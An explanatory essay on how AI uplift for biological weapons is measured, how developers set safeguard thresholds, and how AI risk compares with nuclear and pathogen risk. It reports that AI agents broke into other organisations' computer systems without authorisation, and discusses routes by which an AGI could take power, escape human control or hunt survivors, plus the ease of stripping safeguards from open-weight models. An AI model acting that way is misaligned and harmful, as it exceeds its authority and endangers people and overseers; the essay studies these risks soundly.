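Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. Someone who has already done a task once is no longer new to it, so researchers compare two groups of similar people, one with AI and one without. Both groups do harmless tasks that require some of the abilities needed to cause harm. The best studies assign people to the groups at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

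How much AI adds depends on what the people without AI are allowed to use. Suppose 6 per cent of novices complete a difficult project with the help of a new AI model. This figure and the success rates below are invented.

| What the comparison group uses | Its success rate | Relative effect of the new model | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 2% | 3 times as many succeed | 4 points higher |
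| Internet search and last year's AI model | 4% | 1.5 times as many | 2 points higher |
| Internet search and an expert who answers questions | 12% | half as many | 6 points lower |

A government that wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed the danger should use the first row. A company deciding whether to release one more model might prefer the second. The third is relevant to a state weapons programme, which can hire experts, but less so to a lone attacker, who is unlikely to find an expert willing to help.

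Relative and absolute increases can also give opposite impressions. An increase from 2 to 6 per cent triples the success rate but adds only 40 successes for every 1,000 people who try. An increase from 40 to 60 per cent multiplies the rate by 1.5 but adds 200 successes.

AI companies and their critics often disagree about what people could already do without AI. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts who test AI products report that several chatbots gave them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information. Even if that is true, the chatbots could still provide some uplift, because a novice with a search engine has to know what to look for. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said of one chatbot, "It was answering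 questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." But his experience doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried the same thing without the chatbot.

Using another AI model as the baseline can hide a gradual increase in what people can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either Beam, which its developer was about to release, or Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial included no laboratory work and found no statistically significant difference. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The graders may have found all the plans poor, which would support that conclusion, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because two models that helped equally would also show no difference. If ten models in a row each added two percentage points to a success rate that began at 2 per cent, each would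 show only a small increase over the one before, but the tenth would bring the rate to 22 per cent.

### Tests on a screen

The best evidence of large uplift comes from work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading AI models. The others had only the internet, with AI summaries in search results turned off. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

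AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. This made them about three and a half times as accurate, though they got more than 80 per cent of the problems wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds of 5 to 95 are 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 per cent.

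One set came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, while expert virologists with the internet scored 22.2 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so the novices were evidently getting much less from the models than they could have. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on this test without a human, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

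AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets. The average score was 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it. Everyone working on this set had received the scientific paper it was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the right source, which AI would have helped with. The set had other flaws, including a missing part of the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence. If they are right, some of the uplift on the other sets came from finding information faster, and a better search engine would have reduced it.

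### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented skills needed to produce a virus.

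The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI and five without it. The organisers had planned for much higher success rates, and most outsiders had expected them too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their average forecasts appear below.

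| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is good evidence that these models could not enable most novices to finish the work, because 73 of the 77 people who had them failed to finish. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI changed the number of rare successes. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, that range would allow a true success rate with AI anywhere from 1.6 to 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, their trial had only a 36 per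 cent chance of detecting it.

People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked and succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, although no single difference was statistically significant among all the participants. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. The model suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect (a value of 1) and a lower chance of success with AI, but the estimated probability that AI helps is 86 per cent. Because the researchers had not planned this analysis, it deserves less weight than the main result.

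A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a common procedure. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

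One of the people behind the Active Site trial described its lessons in a piece for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models appeared. He proposes running a new trial every six months or so to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. He also warns that such trials may understate the danger, since a determined attacker might learn to use AI better than the volunteers did. For example, forty per cent of the volunteers with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the volunteers who used AI most did no better than the rest on the one task where the researchers could check this.

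### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that also held back past weapons programmes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, suggests that bad advice was also part of the problem. One task included a planning decision that people could make on a computer before they touched any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important part of that decision right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task.

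The success rate for the practical part of that task was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), not 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) as the earlier count implied. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. A future trial is therefore likely to show greater uplift, although better AI advice has already failed once to predict laboratory results.

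SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that published the reanalysis, also doubts that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper by its scientists, distinguishes basic laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. The paper argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills. The Active Site trial gives this view mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group completed a task that the organisers had expected to be hard for beginners, but more than 90 per cent of both groups failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

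Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than following instructions. Knowing why an experiment failed and how to fix it is an essential skill that textbooks can't fully teach. On this view, AI has to supply judgement as well as information, and results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest it is starting to do so, at least on written questions.

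### Materials and intent

A lack of knowledge and skill may not be what stops most attacks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, and would face technical and practical obstacles throughout. They would also have to be motivated to attack and stay motivated. Guerra says AI could also affect motivation by encouraging someone to cause harm, and that the risk is very hard to test from beginning to end.

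The trials provide almost no evidence about these other barriers. Active Site gave its volunteers a laboratory, supplies and wages, so they did not have to obtain materials or set up in secret. They also had no harmful intent. A large uplift in such a trial would not mean an equally large increase in attacks if people still lacked the materials or motivation. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a researcher who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, focuses on this gap between what such tests measure and the real risk.

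If skill is the main barrier, AI may be most dangerous when used by people who already have some. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Experts would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. AI improved the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

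Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists. METR expects such trials to be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. There are far fewer experts than novices, but each expert starts much closer to being able to do harm, so even a small increase in ability could matter.

### How companies set thresholds

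AI companies use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, puts a model in the "High" biological and chemical category if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a new model can qualify even if last year's models were equally helpful. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 would miss any help that both models provide.

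Anthropic has two thresholds. CB-1 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is for models that could help more capable groups develop novel weapons with the potential for much greater damage. "Meaningfully" and "significantly" are not numbers, so the company has to judge whether a trial result puts a model above any of these thresholds.

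Some of the published judgements are precautions. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. None had shown that a novice could develop such weapons with a model's help. When OpenAI first treated a product as High, in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice that kind of help.

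In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. No outside group has published a laboratory trial that confirms or contradicts this judgment, but outsiders have checked narrower claims. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write instructions for some of the relevant laboratory work. The Active Site trial was also separate from the developers, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board.

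More outside checks of AI models may follow. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026, partly to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so companies whose models the lab might test could supply up to two-thirds of its money.

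Waiting for proof of uplift before building safeguards would be risky because, according to METR, good safeguards take months to develop. They also work only while the developer controls the model. RAND found that removing them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was easy and cheap, and that these models were nearly as capable as the best ones. RAND therefore recommends several layers of defence, including DNA screening and early detection of misuse, so that an attacker who gets the information still faces other obstacles.

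### Why nuclear uplift gets less attention

The main reason, according to Romero-Severson and colleagues, is that governments can control fissile material, while biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature. Advice from an AI model does not get anyone past the controls on fissile material.

Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough fissile material, and AI raises its chance of then building a working bomb from 10 to 40 per cent. Its overall chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. If another group has a 1 in 10 chance of getting what it needs for a biological weapon, the same improvement raises its overall chance from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100. AI makes success four times as likely in both cases, but the absolute increase is 1,000 times larger for the biological weapon.

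Independent researchers also could not easily test nuclear uplift or publish the results, because much of the information needed to write and mark a realistic test is classified. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists nuclear and radiological dangers as a subject for research but sets no threshold for them, and Anthropic's CB thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

The argument from scarce material is weaker for governments, because a country that already enriches uranium has passed the hardest barrier, and AI could help its engineers with the remaining steps. But such a country can also employ its own physicists, so AI's contribution should be measured against what a team of experts could do without it. By that measure, the AI models of 2025 and 2026 would add much less than they do for a novice.

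## How alike are AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens as dangers?

In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They urged the world to make preventing extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock.

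The sentence is about which risks should be priorities, so people could sign it without believing that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, or that it would kill as many people. Suppose somebody thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this century, and nuclear war a 1 in 10 chance of killing 800 million. The expected deaths are 8 million from AI and 80 million from nuclear war. That person could still want governments to make both a priority, particularly if governments were doing much less about AI. The sentence also uses the word "extinction" only for AI.

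Some descriptions of the statement went further than the text people had signed, and suggested that the dangers are about equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote in the New York Times that the signatories wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

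The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI, and to show experts how many others shared that concern, so it contains no argument or estimate. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't show how closely it resembles the dangers of nuclear weapons and pathogens.

### Eight properties

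The comparison below is rough, and the AI column describes the most capable systems of 2026.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism of harm | Yes for blast, heat and fallout; partly for nuclear winter | Yes for infection in general; not for an organism nobody has made | Partly for misuse and accidents; nobody has a tested account of how AI would cause extinction |
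| Material bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Few scarce materials; skill matters more | Advanced chips, to train and run the best models |
| Copies itself | No | Yes, in its hosts | People can copy it easily; a capable agent might copy itself |
| Acts on goals | No | No | Yes, within limits |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Many laboratories have relevant skills; few people have tried to cause mass deaths | Dozens of developers; anyone can download some models |
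| Civilian benefit | Almost none from the weapons; electricity and medicine from nuclear technology | Little from the pathogens; a great deal from biotechnology | A great deal, often from the same systems that could do harm |
| Available defences | Deterrence and shelters; no reliable shield against a large attack | Immunity, vaccines, masks, air filters and quarantine | Safety training, monitoring and shutdown; mostly unproven against more capable systems |
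| Evidence from past harm | Two cities destroyed in 1945 | Natural pandemics have killed many millions; no engineered pandemic is known | Real incidents, but no mass deaths |

Some properties matter much more than others, so counting how many AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens share would be pointless. The most important ones for judging how bad a catastrophe could be are how the danger causes harm, whether it can copy itself and act on goals, and what defences are available.

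### How would the harm happen?

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He regards fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics, such as those over the "population bomb" and the age of famine that a magazine announced in 1964. He suggests that people model their ideas of doom on nuclear war, and that frightening stories spread because they attract attention.

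A record of failed predictions is a good reason for caution, but Lewis's list is selective, and one of his examples may not have failed. He includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, because he puts COVID-19's toll at 7 million over three years. But that is roughly the number of officially recorded deaths, and the true toll was probably nearer 27 million. His explanation of why people fear AI also has no bearing on whether they are right.

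Lewis uses the word "existential" loosely too. He says a nuclear war a few decades ago would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies. That might barely qualify as a global catastrophe, and if it counts as existential, so would a severe engineered pandemic. He is more convincing about the evidence. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do to a city, and the people of two cities have experienced it, but no one can make a similar calculation for AI.

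In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack suggest that AI is less like a sudden nuclear explosion than like nuclear winter, a disruption of global systems with complex and uncertain consequences. Their examples of AI's disruptive effects are disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that make it harder for people to agree on what is real. They fear that comparing AI to nuclear explosions will encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

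Nuclear winter is a good comparison for AI harms that spread from one system to another, because reduced sunlight would ruin harvests and the failed harvests would stop trade. It is a poorer comparison for harms that build up slowly, since it would follow a war, which everybody would notice. Climate scientists can also model the effects of a given amount of soot, but nobody has a comparable model of how much disinformation a democracy can withstand.

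AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that don't resemble nuclear winter at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI agents at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They list five routes to at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- an AGI whose goals conflict with human values takes power
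- a person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from building AGI first
- repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses
- competition leads people to hand over more and more control to AI systems, until they can't get it back.

Of the five routes, gradual collapse is the closest to what Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe. A takeover has no real equivalent among nuclear weapons or pathogens, and a war to prevent AGI might be a nuclear war. No single comparison covers all five routes, so evidence against one doesn't weaken the case for most of the others.

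### Hazards that can pursue survivors

An AI agent can choose steps towards an objective and try others when those fail. A bomb can't do this, and neither can a virus, although it can evolve. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence that agents can pursue an objective in harmful ways their developers did not intend, but not that an agent would try to kill everyone or be able to do so.

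Extinction requires the last survivors to die, so the ability to act on goals matters a great deal. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues that it would not be easy for AI to kill everyone. He calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would not have to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

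A community on a remote island might survive a nuclear war or a pandemic by waiting, but it could not rely on waiting if an AI system was looking for it. The same system would be looking for every other isolated community too, so their chances of survival would be linked. The argument that somebody somewhere would survive is therefore much weaker for a hostile AI than for a nuclear war or a pandemic.

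But the reply assumes that an AI has already taken control of the world and has a reason to kill people. If that happens, Vermeer's doubts about the final step matter less. The reply gives little reason for someone who doubts that AI could take control to change their mind.

### What limits the number of copies?

Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, much as a nuclear weapon needs fissile material. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) regard this similarity as fortunate for anyone who hopes to control both. They report that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models.

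Klyman and Piliero nonetheless think the differences matter more than the similarities. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can tell civilian work from weapons work fairly clearly. The distinction is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because France extracts plutonium from used fuel to power its civilian reactors. But AI has no such distinction, because the same system can help a chemist find a medicine and help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI developers are also mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

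AI is even harder to contain because people can copy a model just by downloading it, whereas each new bomb needs as much plutonium as the first. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards.

AI looks more like a pathogen than a bomb in that it can be copied, but a virus gets the materials for its copies from the people it infects. A copy of an AI model does nothing until it runs on a computer, and the largest models need expensive ones. If each copy needed eight chips, a million copies running at once would need eight million, which somebody, or the AI itself, would have to buy, rent or steal. A shortage of chips could therefore still limit how much a model can do, even once it no longer limits who has the model.

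### Defending bodies and defending societies

The risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that comparing AI to disease makes AI sound more manageable than it is. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time and have been studied extensively. Besides attacking bodies, AI could harm people through their computers, political systems, infrastructure and economies. Few of these evolved or were built to resist attack, and people understand many of them poorly.

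Manheim also compares the institutions. Doctors and laboratories have rules for handling dangerous organisms and know which diseases to report and to which authorities. Laboratory workers generally accept safety rules because they are protected by them too. When he wrote, nobody had established what AI developers should report or to whom, and many researchers opposed safety requirements. Some governments have since begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but these rules are new and have little record of success.

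Readers of the essay challenged Manheim's account of biology. One pointed out that a pathogen can attack crops or ecosystems, and Manheim answered that other hosts also have well-adapted defences. This is true of ordinary diseases, but mirror bacteria worry biologists because those defences might not recognise them. Another reader doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood, since only laboratory tests and trials can show whether a new vaccine will cause a harmful reaction. Manheim replied that biologists at least have accepted tests, even if they are expensive, while AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it.

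His reply identifies a more important difference than the number of targets. A vaccine that passes a trial will usually work in similar patients, but an AI system that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a new situation, with better tools, or when someone tries to misuse it. However, a trial of an existing vaccine offers little reassurance about an organism nobody has made, so this advantage of testing is much smaller for engineered pathogens than for familiar diseases.

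### Lessons that do not need a likeness

One reader objected that we can't say whether AI and biological risk are alike without specifying in what respect. Two men, for example, may have nearly identical anatomy but completely different taste in films. Manheim offered to soften his title. He accepts using COVID-19 to explain why people should act early against something that grows exponentially, but strongly opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

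Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, similarly defends the nuclear comparison. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and found that many of these uses don't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. For example, strategists can borrow deterrence theory and learn from where it doesn't fit AI.

Failures to control nuclear weapons can also offer lessons for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study that Hatz reviewed concludes that countries will also reject an AI agreement that locks in a rival's lead. In another, Toby Ord draws on the Soviet theft of Manhattan Project secrets to argue that AI developers should not postpone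 safety research until just before they build a powerful system. Their ideas would leak, he argues, and close competitors would leave them little time.

Nuclear history can also make people take ambitious proposals more seriously. American leaders once considered giving up their monopoly on the bomb, so international control of advanced AI may be more realistic than it sounds. This is the weakest of these uses of nuclear history, because the American proposal failed.

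Hatz's findings are a good answer to critics who reject every lesson from nuclear history because AI is different. But she selected works written to draw such lessons, so it isn't surprising that they contain some. Her defence also applies to policy, not to estimates of danger. The destruction of Hiroshima is evidence about what another nuclear bomb would do because that bomb would work in the same way, but AI works differently, so Hiroshima is not evidence about how many people AI might kill.

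### Inspectors for AI

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Copying an institution, unlike drawing a general lesson, requires the two technologies to be alike in the ways that make the institution work.

The shortage of advanced chips would make an AI treaty easier to check, since few companies can make them and a large data centre is difficult to hide. In one of the studies Hatz reviewed, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than checking nuclear treaties has been, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the necessary methods in advance.

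The comparison between chips and uranium has limits, though. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Inspectors who found them would still have to determine what the chips were computing, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. The inspectors would also be too late if someone had already copied a dangerous model elsewhere.

Training an AI to a given level of ability also takes less computing as programmers find better methods, whereas the laws of physics determine how much uranium a bomb needs. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train and better methods halved that number every year, it would take about 98 chips after ten years. An inspector could easily find the original data centre but would have little hope of finding every room with 98 chips.

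Inspection therefore works much better for a narrow promise, such as a limit on the largest training runs, than for a general promise not to build dangerous AI. Even the narrow limit would need frequent revision. Hatz also reports that today's disagreement about the dangers of AI is a political obstacle, which several scholars contrast with the broad agreement about nuclear danger that followed Hiroshima.

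Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what countries do with AI than try to stop them from having it. They cite the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required advance warning of some of them, without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require countries to announce large training runs or report dangerous incidents. It would stay useful as the technology changed, but a secret training run would be much harder for a rival to detect than a ship coming too close.

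### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Peter Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they expect that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others, so its rivals would have good reason to sabotage any attempt to build it first. Each country would hold back because it expected sabotage. The possible attacks range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, which the three authors consider a last resort.

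The proposal's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which countries threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under the proposal, countries would instead threaten to attack before a rival finishes building its AI, which is more like Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

A simple game shows why the threat of sabotage might work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a payoff of 4 for a country that races alone and 0 for the rival it leaves behind. If both race, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 3. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a restrained rival can sabotage a lone racer with probability s, which reduces the racer's payoff to 0. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4(1 − s), which is less than 3 when s is above 25 per cent. The threat can therefore deter a country even if sabotage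 might fail, but that country has to believe the chance of success is above 25 per cent. A government that thought its data centres were secure, and put s at 10 per cent, would expect a payoff of 3.6 and would race.

Better security could therefore make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden system might then bomb the rival's data centre and risk a nuclear war. They also doubt that deterrence could last, because attacks on large data centres would not stop researchers from finding better methods that eventually made such facilities unnecessary. They still think the arrangement might buy time for safety research and negotiation, and they can't say whether it is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation than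 an unrestrained race would be.

Other properties in the table further weaken the threat. Stolen copies of a model could survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained. Private developers might not know what would prompt a foreign government to attack. An AI system that had escaped human control might not respond to threats against its country. Data centres may also serve hospitals and banks, so attacking them could harm civilians in a way that destroying a missile silo need not.

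Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because other countries could regard an attempt to dominate them with superintelligence as an act of war. It adds that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have reason to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks. Such preparations may indeed happen anyway, but stable deterrence also requires both sides to know which actions would trigger an attack.

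Some strategists borrow a different idea from the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike made deterrence more stable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

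Resilience helps only if a country can survive being second in AI. If a small lead were enough to win control of the world, no amount of resilience would reassure the country that was losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the second country might survive, since a slightly better AI may not be enough to defeat a rival that has nuclear weapons.

### When one danger increases another

Arnscheidt et al. (2025) observe that researchers often study dangers such as nuclear war and advanced AI separately, although they all arise within one interconnected global system. AI and nuclear war are especially closely linked because AI could weaken deterrence by helping a country find its enemy's submarines and missiles. Even the fear of this might lead a government to launch early in a crisis.

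Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe other ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Fast autonomous weapons might disable the systems that leaders use to command their nuclear forces. Leaders who rely on AI advice might also have less time to correct a mistake or call the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. They acknowledge that AI could instead lower the risk if it gave more reliable advice than people do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war any time soon, but is making people more likely to start one.

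AI may also add to the danger from engineered pathogens, by helping people make them who would otherwise lack the skill. A catastrophe could therefore belong to two categories, which makes separate estimates hard to combine. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century would be 10 per cent without AI and is 13 per cent with it. One researcher puts the nuclear risk at 13 per cent. Another puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 8 per cent, including the extra 3 points of nuclear war. Adding their figures gives 21 per cent but counts the 3 points twice. The combined risk is at most 18 per cent, and it is lower if any of the remaining AI catastrophes would coincide with a nuclear war.

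Ranking the dangers has the same problem, because those 3 points belong to both. Abolishing nuclear weapons could remove them, and so could keeping AI from disturbing deterrence. A policy can also reduce one danger while increasing another. A government that threatened to bomb its rivals' data centres might delay dangerous AI but make nuclear war more likely, so judging that policy only by its effect on AI could leave everyone less safe.
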